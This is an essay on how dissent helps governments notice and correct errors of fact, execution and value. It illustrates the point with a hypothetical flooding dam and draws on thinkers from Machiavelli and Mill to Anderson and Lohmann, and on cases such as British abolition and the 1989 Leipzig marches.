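# Dissent as error correction in government, and what is lost when it is suppressed

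## What does it mean for a government to correct its errors?

Dissent is any expressed disagreement with those who govern, including a farmer's complaint to a tax collector, a lawsuit against a ministry, a hostile editorial, a strike and an armed revolt. Much of the writing about dissent concerns whether people have a right to disobey and what a state may do to them if they do. Many philosophers and political scientists have also argued that dissent is useful, because criticism and protest show rulers where they have gone wrong and press them to put it right. On this view, a government that silences its critics damages its own ability to govern. Sceptics answer that protesters are often mistaken, that they may speak only for themselves, and that unrest can do more harm than the policy that set it off.

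A government corrects an error in four steps. Someone notices that a policy, a ruler or a moral assumption is wrong, that knowledge reaches those in power, they have reason to act on it, and they change course or are replaced by people who will. The third step is needed because rulers who know of an error may not want to fix it.

### How each step can fail

Suppose a government builds a dam in the hills to supply its capital with electricity. When heavy rain fills the reservoir, the operators open the gates at night to protect the wall, and the water unintentionally floods eleven villages downstream. The government can fail to correct this error in any of four ways, even if everything else works.

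Perhaps nobody notices that opening the dam's gates floods the valley. The valley flooded in wet years before the dam existed, so the villagers blame the rain. The operators log when they open the gates, and the villagers remember when the floods came, but no one has ever compared the dates. The minister would gladly help, and a new gate schedule would cost little, but nobody knows to report the problem.

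Or suppose a schoolteacher does compare the dates and takes her list to the district officer. His promotion depends on a calm district, so he writes to the capital that the wet season passed without incident. The minister would have acted on the truth but never learns it.

Suppose instead that the officer is honest, and that the minister receives the list and believes it. But factory owners in the capital want the reservoir kept full, the villages are in a district his party is sure to win, and no newspaper will embarrass him, so he files the letter without acting on it.

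Finally, even if the minister has every reason to act, he may be unable to. A thirty-year contract with the electricity company may set the level of the reservoir, or the prime minister may overrule him in a country with no procedure for removing a prime minister.

The valley floods in all four stories, so they look the same to someone there, but the remedies have little in common. Protecting honest officials would have got the teacher's list to the capital, but it would have done nothing about the contract.

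The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of democracy around the possibility of replacing rulers. In *From the archives*, Popper (1988) argued that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule, when the practical question was how to arrange a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His answer was dismissal by majority vote. He did not think the majority would usually be right, and he called the procedure very imperfect but better than any other yet invented. But people who have lived through a government's term and felt its effects have at least some qualification to judge it.

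This is a modest claim, since voters can remove the minister without telling his successor anything about gates. Popper did expect a party that lost two or three elections in a row to look for new ideas. But he expected this mainly where there are two large parties and voters can tell whom to blame, and many democracies have chosen systems that he thought made blame harder to assign.

### Mistakes of fact, of execution and of value

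In the story so far, the engineers did not know what the gates did downstream, a mistake of fact that a flood gauge might have revealed. Suppose instead that they knew, and wrote a rule to sound a siren and then open the gates slowly over six hours. If the operators, short of staff, skip the siren and open all the gates in one hour, the mistake is in how they carried out a sound plan.

Even if the operators follow the rule exactly, and everyone hears the siren and leaves in time, the water still destroys the tenant farmers' crops every wet year. The planners foresaw this and set aside compensation for landowners but not for tenants, because they thought tenants had no claim worth counting. The ministry's figures for power, cost and lives lost are all excellent. If there is a mistake, it is in the planners' values, and no official indicator will show it, because the planners also chose what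 to measure.

The "if" is needed because nothing can settle the tenants' case the way the river settles a dispute about the gates or the written rule settles one about the operators. Someone who thinks moral views are only preferences will say that planners and tenants want different things and that neither is in error. A weaker reading avoids some of this disagreement by counting a moral assumption as mistaken if those who hold it would give it up after hearing out the people it harms. Even then, the tenants' anger is evidence of an error but not proof, since landowners who lose an unjust privilege get angry too.

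Correction tends to fail at different steps for different kinds of error. Errors of fact often go uncorrected because nobody has checked. When a policy is carried out badly, the people who know most about the failure have the most to lose by reporting it. A mistake of value can persist even when it is fully reported, because a minister may read all of the tenants' complaint and not recognise that it describes a mistake.

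### From complaint to revolt, and the option of leaving

A tenant who has lost his crop can complain to a neighbour, sign a petition, sue, talk to a reporter, vote against the government, join a march, block the road to the dam or, at the extreme, take up arms. Many of these acts are contestation, which is dissent that challenges a decision or a ruler and demands an answer, through courts, elections, the press or street protests. Contestation need not break any law. Complaining to a neighbour is dissent but not contestation.

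Dissent tends to become riskier for the dissenter and more troublesome for the government as it moves from petition to uprising, but it also tends to give less detail about what is wrong. A petition can list dates, gates and fields, while a crowd can convey only a few slogans. After an uprising, ministers may have to guess which of twenty grievances began it.

People can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote a book in 1970 about the choice between leaving and objecting. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defined exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve the relationship by communicating. A shopper uses exit by changing brands and voice by writing to the manufacturer. The market is his model case of exit, but people can use both, as when a family moves to the city and publishes its reasons.

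According to Tufts University's short guide to the book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, exit can push a group to change because departures signal dissatisfaction. Voice is often harder and more stressful, and the guide treats the loss of both options as a sign of oppression. But a government can learn little from exit. The census shows that the eleven villages are shrinking, but the cause may be the floods or better wages in the capital, and the families who could have explained have left. A family that leaves without expressing any objection has not dissented, though a careful official might still look into why it left.

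### Information and pressure

*Listen Closely*, a Public Books essay on Hirschman's book fifty years later, recounts his optimism about voice. He assumed that governments and firms would heed citizens agitating for change, but they can hear citizens without heeding them.

Dissent has an information function, which is to tell a government something it did not know. It also has a pressure function, which is to impose consequences on a government that knows of an error and does nothing. A minister who had never heard of the floods learns of them from the teacher's list. When the villagers block the road a year after he has filed the list, they have no new facts to offer, but they make it harder for him to keep ignoring the floods.

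One way to separate information from pressure is to ask whether the dissent would have moved the minister if he had already known about the problem. If not, its value lay in the information it gave him. If so, it worked at least partly by pressure. A gauge on the riverbank could replace the teacher's list but not the roadblock, because a minister can ignore a gauge without facing consequences.

Most acts of dissent both inform the government and press it to act. The roadblock puts pressure on the minister, but it also shows him how many people are willing to lose a day's work over the floods, which he may not have known. The distinction still matters, because anything that replaces dissent as a source of knowledge may leave the government with no one to push it to act. People can also apply pressure whether or not they are right. Factory owners who want the reservoir kept full can threaten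 to close their plants, and the threat may sway the minister as much as the villagers' roadblock does.

### Ways of making a valley quiet

A government that would rather not face marches has several courses open to it. They differ in what becomes of the grievance.

| Course | What the government does in the valley | What becomes of the grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive repression: punishing or breaking up dissent after it has appeared | Police disperse the march and jail its leaders | It remains, and the ministry has had a chance to hear it |
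| Preventive repression: blocking dissent before it appears | Police detain the teacher before she can call a meeting, and close the square | It remains, and the ministry may never hear it |
| Prevention by remedy: removing the grievance that would have caused the unrest | The ministry changes the gate schedule | It ends, because the floods end |
| Persuasion that stops the grievance from being felt | Schools and broadcasters teach that the floods are an act of nature | The villagers no longer feel it, and the floods go on |

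Authoritarian leaders hold on to power primarily by preventing opponents from organising, according to *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018). They leave this to specialised security agencies. Much of the work involves identifying and watching people, which produces little that anyone could film. News coverage tends to show reactive repression, with crowds and tear gas.

Fear also suppresses some dissent without any arrest. Ritter and Conrad (2016) stress in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that governments and dissidents each act on what they expect the other to do. If the teacher expects the police to come, she never calls her meeting, and the police have no one to detain. An observer counting marches and arrests would record none, even though dissent had been suppressed.

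A government can prevent dissent through preventive repression or by fixing the problem behind it, and both can begin in the same way. Suppose an informer tells the ministry that the teacher is collecting dates. The ministry can use the tip to detain her or to investigate the gates, and for some weeks nobody outside the ministry could tell which it had chosen.

Persuasion is harder to classify, because some of it is honest. Officials might use true figures to show the villagers that opening the gates at night saves a town downstream, and the villagers might accept the loss as fair. In the table's case, the villagers have accepted something false and cannot check it. Much of ordinary politics falls between these two cases, with governments giving some true reasons and leaving out others.

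### Why quiet is hard to read

A country may have no protests because it is governed well and people have little to complain about. But people may also be hiding their grievances out of fear, or they may have been persuaded not to see the harm they suffer as a grievance.

The sociologist Steven Lukes worked out the third possibility in a dispute about how to study power. One school, which included the political scientist Robert Dahl, studied open decisions on contested issues to see who won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that the powerful also keep issues from coming up at all. But they thought that an observer who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with the way things are. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, whose argument dates from 1974, rejected this presumption because equating the absence of grievance with genuine consensus rules out manipulated consensus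 "by definitional fiat". He argued that one person can have power over another by shaping what he wants, and that the most insidious use of power is to prevent people from having grievances in the first place. Control of information, the mass media and upbringing can all do this without the total thought control of dystopian novels. People may then accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, because it seems natural, or because they believe God ordained it.

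If people can be harmed without feeling it, somebody has to say what their real interests are, and an outsider who claims to know those interests better than they do may only be substituting his own preferences. Lukes held that such claims rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. Suitable evidence is easier to describe for the dam than for most political questions. If the fear lifted, the frightened villagers would start to talk, while the contented and the persuaded would both stay quiet. To tell the contented from the persuaded, someone would have to show them the logbook, or take them to a valley where the operators run the gates differently, and see whether they still thought the floods were natural. A government that allowed this would be giving up the controls that had kept the valley quiet, which is a reason to expect that few would allow it.

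Observers with no stake in the quiet can also overlook resistance. As a young researcher, John Gaventa, a student of Lukes, asked why people in a poor and very unequal mining valley in Appalachia did not rebel. He concluded that local elites had won the open decisions, kept important issues off the agenda and, over time, instilled a sense of powerlessness. In *Beyond the Prepositions*, Gaventa (2020) reported that he had since come across dozens of examples of organising and resistance there, some new and some he had not observed the first time. The political scientist James Scott had already argued that the original book underplayed resistance. Gaventa had left room for this in his opening question, which was why one finds, "or appear[s] to find", quiescence. He missed some of the resistance even though he was on the spot, sympathised with the miners and was looking for rebellion. A minister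 in a distant capital who reads a district officer's report that the valley is calm has much less to go on.

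## Why have philosophers held that dissent exposes errors?

King Li of Zhou, who ruled in northern China in the ninth century BCE, took his people's silence as proof that he had won. The *Guoyu*, a collection of speeches and stories by an unknown author of about the fourth century BCE, tells how he silenced them. According to Eric Henry's translation in *Tales From The Principalities*, the king ruled harshly and people spoke ill of him, so he set a shaman to watch for critics and killed everyone the shaman named. People stopped talking, and when they met on the road they only exchanged looks. The king told his minister, the Duke of Shao, that he had put an end to criticism.

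The duke answered that stopping people's mouths is worse than stopping a river, since a blocked river bursts its dike and many people die. He said a ruler should let people speak, just as those who manage rivers let the water drain. The king ignored him, and three years later his subjects drove him into exile.

Later philosophers gave other reasons for allowing dissent. They argued that human judgement is fallible, that bad rulers have to be replaceable, that policies often turn out badly after a vote, and that the powerful can fail to see a moral wrong such as slavery. Each of these arguments, like the duke's, rests on an assumption that can be false.

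### Tumult as a warning

The duke made two claims. The first, about safety, was that people have grievances whether or not they voice them, so a king who enforces silence is creating trouble for later. The second was about knowledge. When people speak, he said, the king can see which measures help and which do harm, and act accordingly. He listed the people a good king hears before he deliberates, among them ministers with poems, blind musicians with songs, archivists with records and tutors with criticisms, while others pass on the sayings of the common people. None of them has a vote, and the king makes the decision himself after hearing them all.

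The safety claim depends on comparing anger to a river, but anger may not build up the same way. A dammed river keeps rising while the rain falls, whereas frightened people may give up, move away or teach their children to keep quiet. A cynical king could also let people speak just to relieve their anger (the sociologist Lewis Coser later wrote of "safety valves") and change nothing.

Li's exile is not much evidence either. The author lived some five centuries later and knew how the reign had ended. Henry notes that nearly all the tales in the collection centre on a wise person's prediction that comes true. In another tale, a minister warns a later king, Xuan, not to take a census. Xuan takes it anyway, and the state falls in the next reign. Xuan had reigned for forty-seven years, but because his kingdom fell soon afterwards, the storytellers had to give him some fatal mistakes. A collection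 put together this way is unlikely to include a king who silenced his critics and came to no harm.

Niccolò Machiavelli, writing in the 1510s, thought that people needed some means of making their rulers respond to dissent. His *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* argues that every republic contains nobles and common people who want different things, and that all laws that favour liberty come out of the conflict between them. Many writers had described early Rome as a disorderly city that only luck and good soldiers had saved. Machiavelli replied that they had paid more attention to the noise of Rome's tumults than to the results. The Roman commons shouted in the streets, shut their shops, walked out of the city and refused to enlist. The Senate needed them as soldiers, so it had to give them part of what they wanted. One result was the tribunes, officials whose job was to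 protect the commons.

Machiavelli also wrote that in more than three hundred years these quarrels sent no more than eight or ten citizens into exile and led to very few executions. He thought a free people's demands rarely endanger liberty, because they arise from oppression or the fear of it. If the fear is groundless, someone the people trust can talk them out of it in a public assembly. Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century and Samuel Huntington in the twentieth feared disorder much more, while the republican philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of government around citizens' power to contest its decisions.

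Machiavelli's count ends at a convenient point for his argument, with the Gracchi, two brothers who tried as tribunes to redistribute public land in the late second century BCE. Their opponents killed both of them, and over the next hundred years political violence in Rome grew into the civil wars that ended the republic. Later in the *Discourses*, Machiavelli blamed the quarrel over land for the republic's ruin, though he added that the nobles' ambition would probably have ruined it sooner if the commons had not resisted. So on his own account, the conflict between nobles and commons first made Rome free and then helped to destroy it. He gives readers little help in telling, during such a conflict, which of these effects it is having.

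Thomas Jefferson went further than Machiavelli and defended an uprising that he thought was mistaken. In 1786 farmers in western Massachusetts, many of them indebted veterans of the war of independence, took up arms and closed the courts that were enforcing debts, in what became known as Shays's Rebellion. Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison on 30 January 1787 that the rebels' acts were "absolutely unjustifiable", but that a little rebellion now and then was a good thing, as necessary in politics as storms are in nature. Three weeks later he told Abigail Adams that people would often resist their government when they were in the wrong, and that this was better than their never resisting at all.

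Jefferson gave his reasons most fully in his November letter to William S. Smith. He wrote that the rebels had acted out of ignorance, not wickedness. The people cannot all be well informed all the time, and those who have the facts wrong will be discontented in proportion to how important those facts are. He would have worried if people had believed such things and stayed quiet, since that would mean they no longer cared what their government did. He proposed correcting the rebels' facts and pardoning them.

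On this view a mistaken revolt is a nuisance, but it shows that people are willing to resist. Most of its value comes from the pressure function of dissent, because officials who see this willingness will be more careful. In January Jefferson had told Edward Carrington, a Virginian politician, that the people are the only censors of their governors and that even their errors help to keep governors honest. Jefferson added that if the public ever stopped paying attention, he, Carrington, Congress, the judges and the governors would all become wolves.

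Writing from Paris, far from the revolt, Jefferson made light of the deaths, asking Smith what a few lives lost in a century or two could matter. His remedy also depends on the government being right about who is misinformed. If officials wrongly assume that the rebels have their facts wrong, they will offer explanations when the rebels need relief. Jefferson may have made this mistake himself. In January he had told Madison that a stoppage of trade had made money scarce in the eastern states, which is a real hardship, but by November he blamed the revolt on ignorance. Massachusetts voters seem to have disagreed with him. They replaced their governor in the spring of 1787, and the new legislature cut taxes and gave debtors some relief.

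In his letter to Madison, Jefferson also observed that unsuccessful rebellions generally entrench the abuses that provoked them. He meant this as a reason to punish rebels mildly, but it is also a reason to doubt that a little rebellion is reliably good for government.

### Fallibility, and the three cases in *On Liberty*

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill asked what people lose when a government or public opinion silences someone. He considered the cases where the silenced opinion is true, false or partly true.

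John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who forbids an opinion because it is false assumes his own infallibility. If a dissenting opinion is true, those who silence it lose the chance to correct their error. They may be certain that it is false, but people in the past were just as certain of things that almost everyone now rejects. Mill's example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought the wisest and gentlest ruler of his age, and who persecuted the Christians because he believed they would dissolve society.

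Mill argued that a belief is safe to act on when everyone has been free to refute it and nobody has managed to. He was answering the objection that governments must levy taxes and fight wars on uncertain beliefs, so they may ban harmful opinions on the same basis. A government that bans attempts to refute a belief removes the reason for trusting it. If the ministry says that rain causes the floods, and has jailed the only teacher who compared the dates, the lack of dissent is no evidence that its explanation is correct.

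Mill thought that people lose by silencing an opinion even when it is false. Suppose the teacher is wrong and the rain really is to blame. To answer her, the engineers have to check the logbook and the rainfall records and work out why. If nobody ever challenges them, they keep repeating that the rain is to blame without knowing how anyone found that out. In time they may forget what the claim means in practice, and fail to notice when a new gate makes it false.

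Mill thought that, most commonly, each side in a disagreement is partly right. One side might say that a valley has always flooded and the other that its gates cause the floods, when the valley always flooded a little and the gates have made it much worse. He also thought a healthy country needs both a party of order and a party of reform, because opposition from each largely keeps the other sensible.

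Mill also wrote that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, but not through experience alone, because someone has to say what the experience means. For example, the villagers still blamed the rain after years of floods.

The judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected to Mill in 1873 that a censor need not claim to be infallible, because a government may ban an opinion it thinks dangerous, whether or not the opinion is true. Mill had anticipated part of this objection by pointing out that whether an opinion is useful or dangerous is also a matter of opinion, and needs as much discussion as any other. But he made an exception for immediate danger. In his example, a newspaper may say that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a man who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. So his argument does not protect much of what Machiavelli's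 Romans and Jefferson's farmers did.

A more damaging objection is that the truth does not reliably win. Mill agreed that persecution can defeat it, and called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood. He pointed out that reformers had broken with the Catholic Church many times before Luther and that the authorities had crushed them. He thought the only advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when it can survive. Mill's argument strengthens the case against persecution, but it does not show that truth wins when everyone is free to speak.

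In *Epistemic Arrogance and the Value of Political Dissent*, the philosopher Michael Lynch identifies gaps in a simple version of Mill's argument for dissent. On this version, dissent from a policy either defeats people's reasons for supporting it or leaves those reasons intact or stronger, so either way they are likely to end up with more true beliefs. But dissent is accurate only about as often as any other criticism, and people learn from inaccurate criticism only if they can recognise that it is inaccurate. If they cannot, it may persuade them. Accurate criticism also does not help a listener who, like a colleague in one of Lynch's examples, politely answers each point but is only waiting for his turn to speak.

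Mill admitted that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme, and he thought it mainly benefited calmer bystanders. His argument therefore depends on a good number of bystanders having some influence over what the government does, and a country divided into two hostile camps may have few of them.

### Small reforms and removable rulers

People in power can ignore dissent even when nobody suppresses it. Popper's answer, as he restated it in 1988, was to make sure that people can vote their rulers out. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he combined this with an argument about how large a reform should be.

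Popper reasoned that every reformer makes mistakes because nobody can foresee all the effects of a new institution. If unemployment insurance or a new kind of arbitration court goes wrong, the damage is limited and a later government can repair it. Popper called such limited reform piecemeal social engineering and contrasted it with "Utopian" engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society according to a plan. A government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result, so it cannot learn much from its failures.

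Popper thought that the size of a reform also affects how a government treats criticism. Rebuilding a society causes many people hardship over a long time, and a government determined to finish has to ignore most of their complaints. In suppressing unreasonable objections, it will also suppress reasonable ones. Even a benevolent dictator has trouble learning whether his measures are working, because his rule discourages criticism and he rarely hears complaints. Popper accepted violent revolution where a tyrant had made peaceful reform impossible, provided that its only aim was to create a state in which people could make reforms without violence.

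This argument is convincing for a policy like the gate schedule, which a ministry can change without affecting much else. It assumes that the error is small enough to fix separately and that people can agree it is an error. Popper thought such agreement fairly easy to reach, because people agree about existing evils such as hunger more readily than about ideals.

Slavery is a hard case on both counts. Slaveholders did not agree that it was an evil, and a government that makes only small corrections may keep improving an institution it ought to end. In 1788 the British Parliament passed a piecemeal reform that limited how many enslaved people a ship could carry for its tonnage, which reduced crowding but left the trade in place. In 1824 the campaigner Elizabeth Heyrick published a pamphlet against gradual abolition, which she thought had let the public feel that something was being done while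 slavery continued.

### What is left to dissent about after a vote

Suppose the country with the dam is a democracy, and voters reject a proposal to change the gate schedule in a referendum. Is there any point in the villagers continuing to object, or should they accept that the vote has settled the question?

In "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compared three accounts of how a democracy can find out what it should do. Dissent is useful after a vote in only one of them, which she drew from John Dewey.

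In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about an odd number of voters choosing between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter chooses independently and has the same probability *p* of being right. Condorcet showed that if *p* is greater than one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If *p* is less than one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the number grows.

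With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8 per cent. The gain is small with three voters but grows quickly as more are added. Even if each voter is right only 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time in a group of 101 voters, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time in a group of 1,001.

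Someone who accepts Condorcet's assumptions has a reason to stop dissenting when she loses. Suppose that 101 voters, each 55 per cent likely to be right, split 56 to 45, and that beforehand either answer was equally likely to be right. Forty-five votes on each side cancel out, and each of the majority's eleven extra votes multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.55/0.45, which brings them to about nine to one. A voter among the 45 should conclude that she was probably mistaken. She gets no later reason to reconsider, because Condorcet's model covers one vote on one question, and no new evidence arrives afterwards.

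There are good reasons to doubt the assumptions. Voters who all rely on the same newspaper are not independent, and a thousand of them may provide little more information than a few. It is also hard to know whether *p* is above one half without already knowing the right answers. These are reasons to distrust the vote, but they do not explain what the villagers could contribute by continuing to object.

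Lu Hong and Scott Page proved the second result, which is about solving problems together rather than counting votes, in 2004. Suppose a committee is looking for the best gate schedule. Everyone ranks any two schedules the same way, and each member has his own method of improving a schedule, which sometimes gets stuck. No member can find the best schedule from every starting point, but for any schedule short of the best, someone in the pool of candidates can improve it. Hong and Page showed that if the pool and the committee are large enough, a randomly chosen committee will do better than an equally large committee of the individually best problem-solvers.

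It works because the best individuals tend to think alike. Five excellent engineers may all get stuck at the same schedule, where a fisherman would suggest a change that none of them would have tried. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem's statement needs repair, and that the repaired version follows trivially from its assumptions. Those assumptions are strong. In particular, everyone on the committee has the same goal and knows how good each schedule is, so the model does not fit factory owners and villagers who want different things from the dam.

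Here disagreement is useful while the committee is talking, because a member who says "I can improve on that" leads the group to a better schedule. Once the committee has found the best schedule, there is nothing left to improve. The members already know how good it is, so nobody can discover after the gates open that they misjudged it.

Dewey thought that much of the learning happens after a government adopts a policy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he proposed that governments treat their policies as working hypotheses and revise them in light of the results. On this view, a referendum decides what the country will try, and people then find out how well it works. Those who live with the results are often best placed to judge them. Dewey wrote that the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it.

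So the villagers can have good reason to object after losing the vote. If they say the floods have become worse since the referendum, they are reporting what happened when the country tried the policy, which no voter could have known when they voted. Anderson counted protests, along with periodic elections, among the ways a democracy learns how its decisions have turned out.

Her example was community forestry in South Asia, where village groups manage local forests. Men largely ran the groups and kept women out of the discussions, although women gathered much of the firewood and fodder and knew things about the forest that the men did not. The groups therefore adopted rules that were unworkable for many women, and were slow to discover the rules' flaws.

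Anderson held that this kind of learning depends on manners as well as laws. In a passage Lynch quotes at the start of his essay, she asks citizens to tolerate dissent, hear everyone out whatever their social status, and give each other reasons instead of threats and insults. Lynch also quotes Dewey's 1939 warning that legal guarantees of free speech are of little use where suspicion, fear and hatred choke the exchange of ideas in daily life.

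Trying a policy as an experiment may not show whether it works. If the ministry changes the gate schedule in the same year that the rains fail, the floods and the complaints will stop whether or not the new schedule is any good. Manor (2023), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, makes this point about the idea that many self-governing communities can learn from each other's experiments. He argues that someone has to plan the experiments, because they need some controls to show what causes what, whereas the moral case for such communities favours letting people form and leave them as they please. Dewey's account of democracy has a similar problem, because people's complaints can show the government where a policy hurts them, but they may well be wrong about why.

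Constant dissent can also keep a policy from being properly tested. If a policy needs ten years to show results, opponents who never stop fighting it may get it abandoned in the third year, before anyone has learned whether they were right.

### Slavery as a moral error

An experiment with the gates can show whether they cause floods, but not whether the tenant farmers deserve compensation. To help answer the second question, dissent would have to correct people's values as well as their factual beliefs. Anderson argued that it can, using Britain's abolition of slavery as her case in "Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress" (2014).

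In the mid-eighteenth century, most of Britain's governing class regarded slavery as an ordinary part of colonial trade. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. From the late 1780s, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, many families gave up sugar, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano published accounts of their lives. Enslaved people ran away, sued and rebelled. At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands in Jamaica joined an uprising that had begun as a plan for a strike, led by Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon.

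Anderson argues that people who have power over others easily come to think that what suits them is right, and that they seldom hear why it is wrong because they do not have to answer to the people they control. Reasoning among themselves does not correct this bias, because they all share it. It can be corrected by contention, her term for people making claims against the powerful in public, in ways that are hard to ignore. Contention forces slaveholders and legislators to hear from the people they have left out of their moral reasoning, and to treat them as people who can make claims.

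Some of this contention was also factual evidence. Defenders of slavery said that the slaves were content, but a revolt by tens of thousands of them made that hard to believe. They also said that Africans were incapable of governing themselves, a claim English readers could compare with Equiano's book. Revolt mattered partly because the enslaved had so few other ways to be heard. In much of the British Caribbean, courts would not accept a slave's testimony against a white person. Lynch argues more generally that where the law itself protects the suppression of information, argument has great difficulty achieving anything, and other forms of dissent may be needed.

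But people's moral views also change because of fashion, propaganda or conquest, so calling this change a correction needs a reason. One reason is that slavery was always wrong and the British eventually noticed. Most readers will agree, but this reasoning is little help in a dispute that is still going on, where each side is equally sure it is right.

Anderson looked instead at how British opinion on slavery changed. Someone who sees a stick look bent in water and straight out of it trusts the second look, because he can explain what distorted the first. British acceptance of slavery had depended on false claims about Africans, on income from the plantations, and on never having to hear from the slaves. It weakened as people confronted those distortions. Making slavery respectable again in Britain would require reviving the false claims and stopping people from hearing the victims, whereas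 nobody had to be kept ignorant to make it disreputable. Many people in Britain also gave up the old view after hearing out those it harmed, which is the mark of a mistaken moral assumption on the weaker reading given earlier.

The historian Eric Williams disputed this history in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain abolished slavery when the slave colonies had lost their economic value. On his account, moral views changed only after economic interests did. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. If Williams was right, the abolitionists may still have been correct about slavery, but their success is weaker evidence that dissent corrects moral errors.

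The correction was also incomplete. The act of 1833 set aside twenty million pounds to compensate slaveholders and nothing for the enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners without wages as "apprentices" until 1838. Like the planners who compensated landowners but not tenants, Parliament changed the policy but kept part of the assumption behind it. After emancipation, many freed people in Jamaica left the plantations to farm for themselves, and sugar production fell. The planters called this a failure, but for the families who left, growing food on their own land was much of the point of being free.

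Anderson's test can also be abused, since the winners of any moral dispute can say that the losers were blinded by self-interest. The planters said much the same about the abolitionists, calling them religious enthusiasts who knew nothing about the colonies. To use the test fairly, people have to identify the distortions without assuming who is right, for instance by asking who has money at stake, whose factual claims turn out to be false, and whose testimony the courts exclude. With slavery, all three count against the planters. In many present disputes, both sides have something to gain and both can speak freely, so the test gives no clear answer.

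Correcting an error can also take a long time. American temperance campaigners believed that they too were correcting a moral error, against opponents with money in the liquor trade, and in 1919 they won a constitutional ban on alcohol. A supporter who compared the movement with abolition that year would have found the resemblance encouraging. Fourteen years later the country repealed the ban. Repeal did not require silencing the campaigners, because many of the ban's supporters had seen how it worked and changed their minds.

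## How much can a government learn from protest and from silence?

If three thousand people march past the ministry to complain that the dam's gates cause floods, the minister learns that they were willing to march, but he still has to work out how likely they are to be right. Economists treat this as a problem about signals, which are actions that let an observer infer something he cannot see for himself. What the minister can infer from the march depends on who would have come if the gates were harmless. If the same three thousand would have marched anyway, he has learned nothing about the floods.

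### Why a costly protest reveals more than a free one

Suppose the ministry opens a telephone line for complaints. A farmer who has lost his whole crop will call, but so will a man with a muddy path and someone whose land stayed dry but who has heard there may be compensation. Because calling costs them nothing, the number of calls is a poor guide to the damage. Marching in the capital means losing a day's wages and risking arrest, so the man with the muddy path will stay at home, while the farmer may think the trip worth making.

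Protesting takes time and effort, so people who turn out tend to have more at stake than those who stay home. Turnout is only a rough guide, though, because the farmers who can spare a day to protest about flooding are not always those whom the floods hurt most. Making protest riskier can also make it less informative. If marchers faced ten years in prison, even most of the flooded farmers would stay home, and the few people who came might be those who would oppose the government whatever it did.

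It is not obvious why anyone takes on the burden of protesting. If the ministry changes the gate schedule, the villagers who stayed at home benefit as much as those who marched, and one more marcher will seldom change the outcome. Social scientists call this the free-rider problem. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1993) showed that self-interested people can still have reason to protest, and worked out what a leader can learn when they do.

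In her model, people have private information about a policy, and each decides whether acting is worth the trouble. The leader sees how many people act. Some extremists protest regardless of their own information, because they want to manipulate his decision. Others stay at home, hoping to gain if he decides in ignorance. Moderates who barely care which policy wins do not act. Activist moderates care enough to act, but do so only if their own experience of the policy has been bad, so the leader can learn about the policy only from their turnout. He therefore estimates how many of the protesters are extremists, subtracts them, and changes the policy if the remaining number is above a critical threshold.

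Suppose the minister knows that about 200 opposition party members will march against anything he does, and he would change the gates only if more than 500 other people came. A crowd of 600 would not change his mind, but a crowd of 900 would. He also misses some of what people know. A villager whose field floods only slightly may have noticed exactly when the water rises but have too little at stake to march.

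The weak point is subtracting opposition supporters from the crowd. A minister who assumes that all the marchers belong to the opposition party, whether there are 900 or many more, will learn nothing from them, and he has an obvious motive for assuming it.

Voters can also draw conclusions from a protest, but doing so does not always help them. In *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (1994), Lohmann studied people who protest before a vote to inform other voters, and found that protest could make mistaken votes less likely. But a vote already pools some of what people know, and in some cases protest added noise and made the result worse.

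### The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig

Lohmann applied these ideas to East Germany. In June 1953 half a million people there joined a revolt, which the authorities put down by force. Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989. Anyone considering a march that autumn had good reason to think it dangerous.

On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* On Monday 2 October up to 20,000 marched around the city centre, although security forces tried to block them, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*. A week later at least 70,000 came, and the police did not shoot. DW partly credits a public appeal for calm by six local figures, three of them officials of the ruling party.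 Someone had secretly filmed the march. The footage aired on West German television and inspired marches across the country, according to ABC News' *German 'Hero City' Celebrates Fall of Berlin Wall*. Turnout in Leipzig peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell three days later.

Lohmann's 1994 article *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* covers forty-two of these Monday demonstrations, in five cycles, up to 1991. She interpreted them as an informational cascade, in which people act partly on what they infer from others' earlier actions. In her account, the crowds made public some of what people had known only privately about how bad the regime was. She argued that the regime could not last once this was public, and that the demonstrations then slowly died out because they had less left to reveal.

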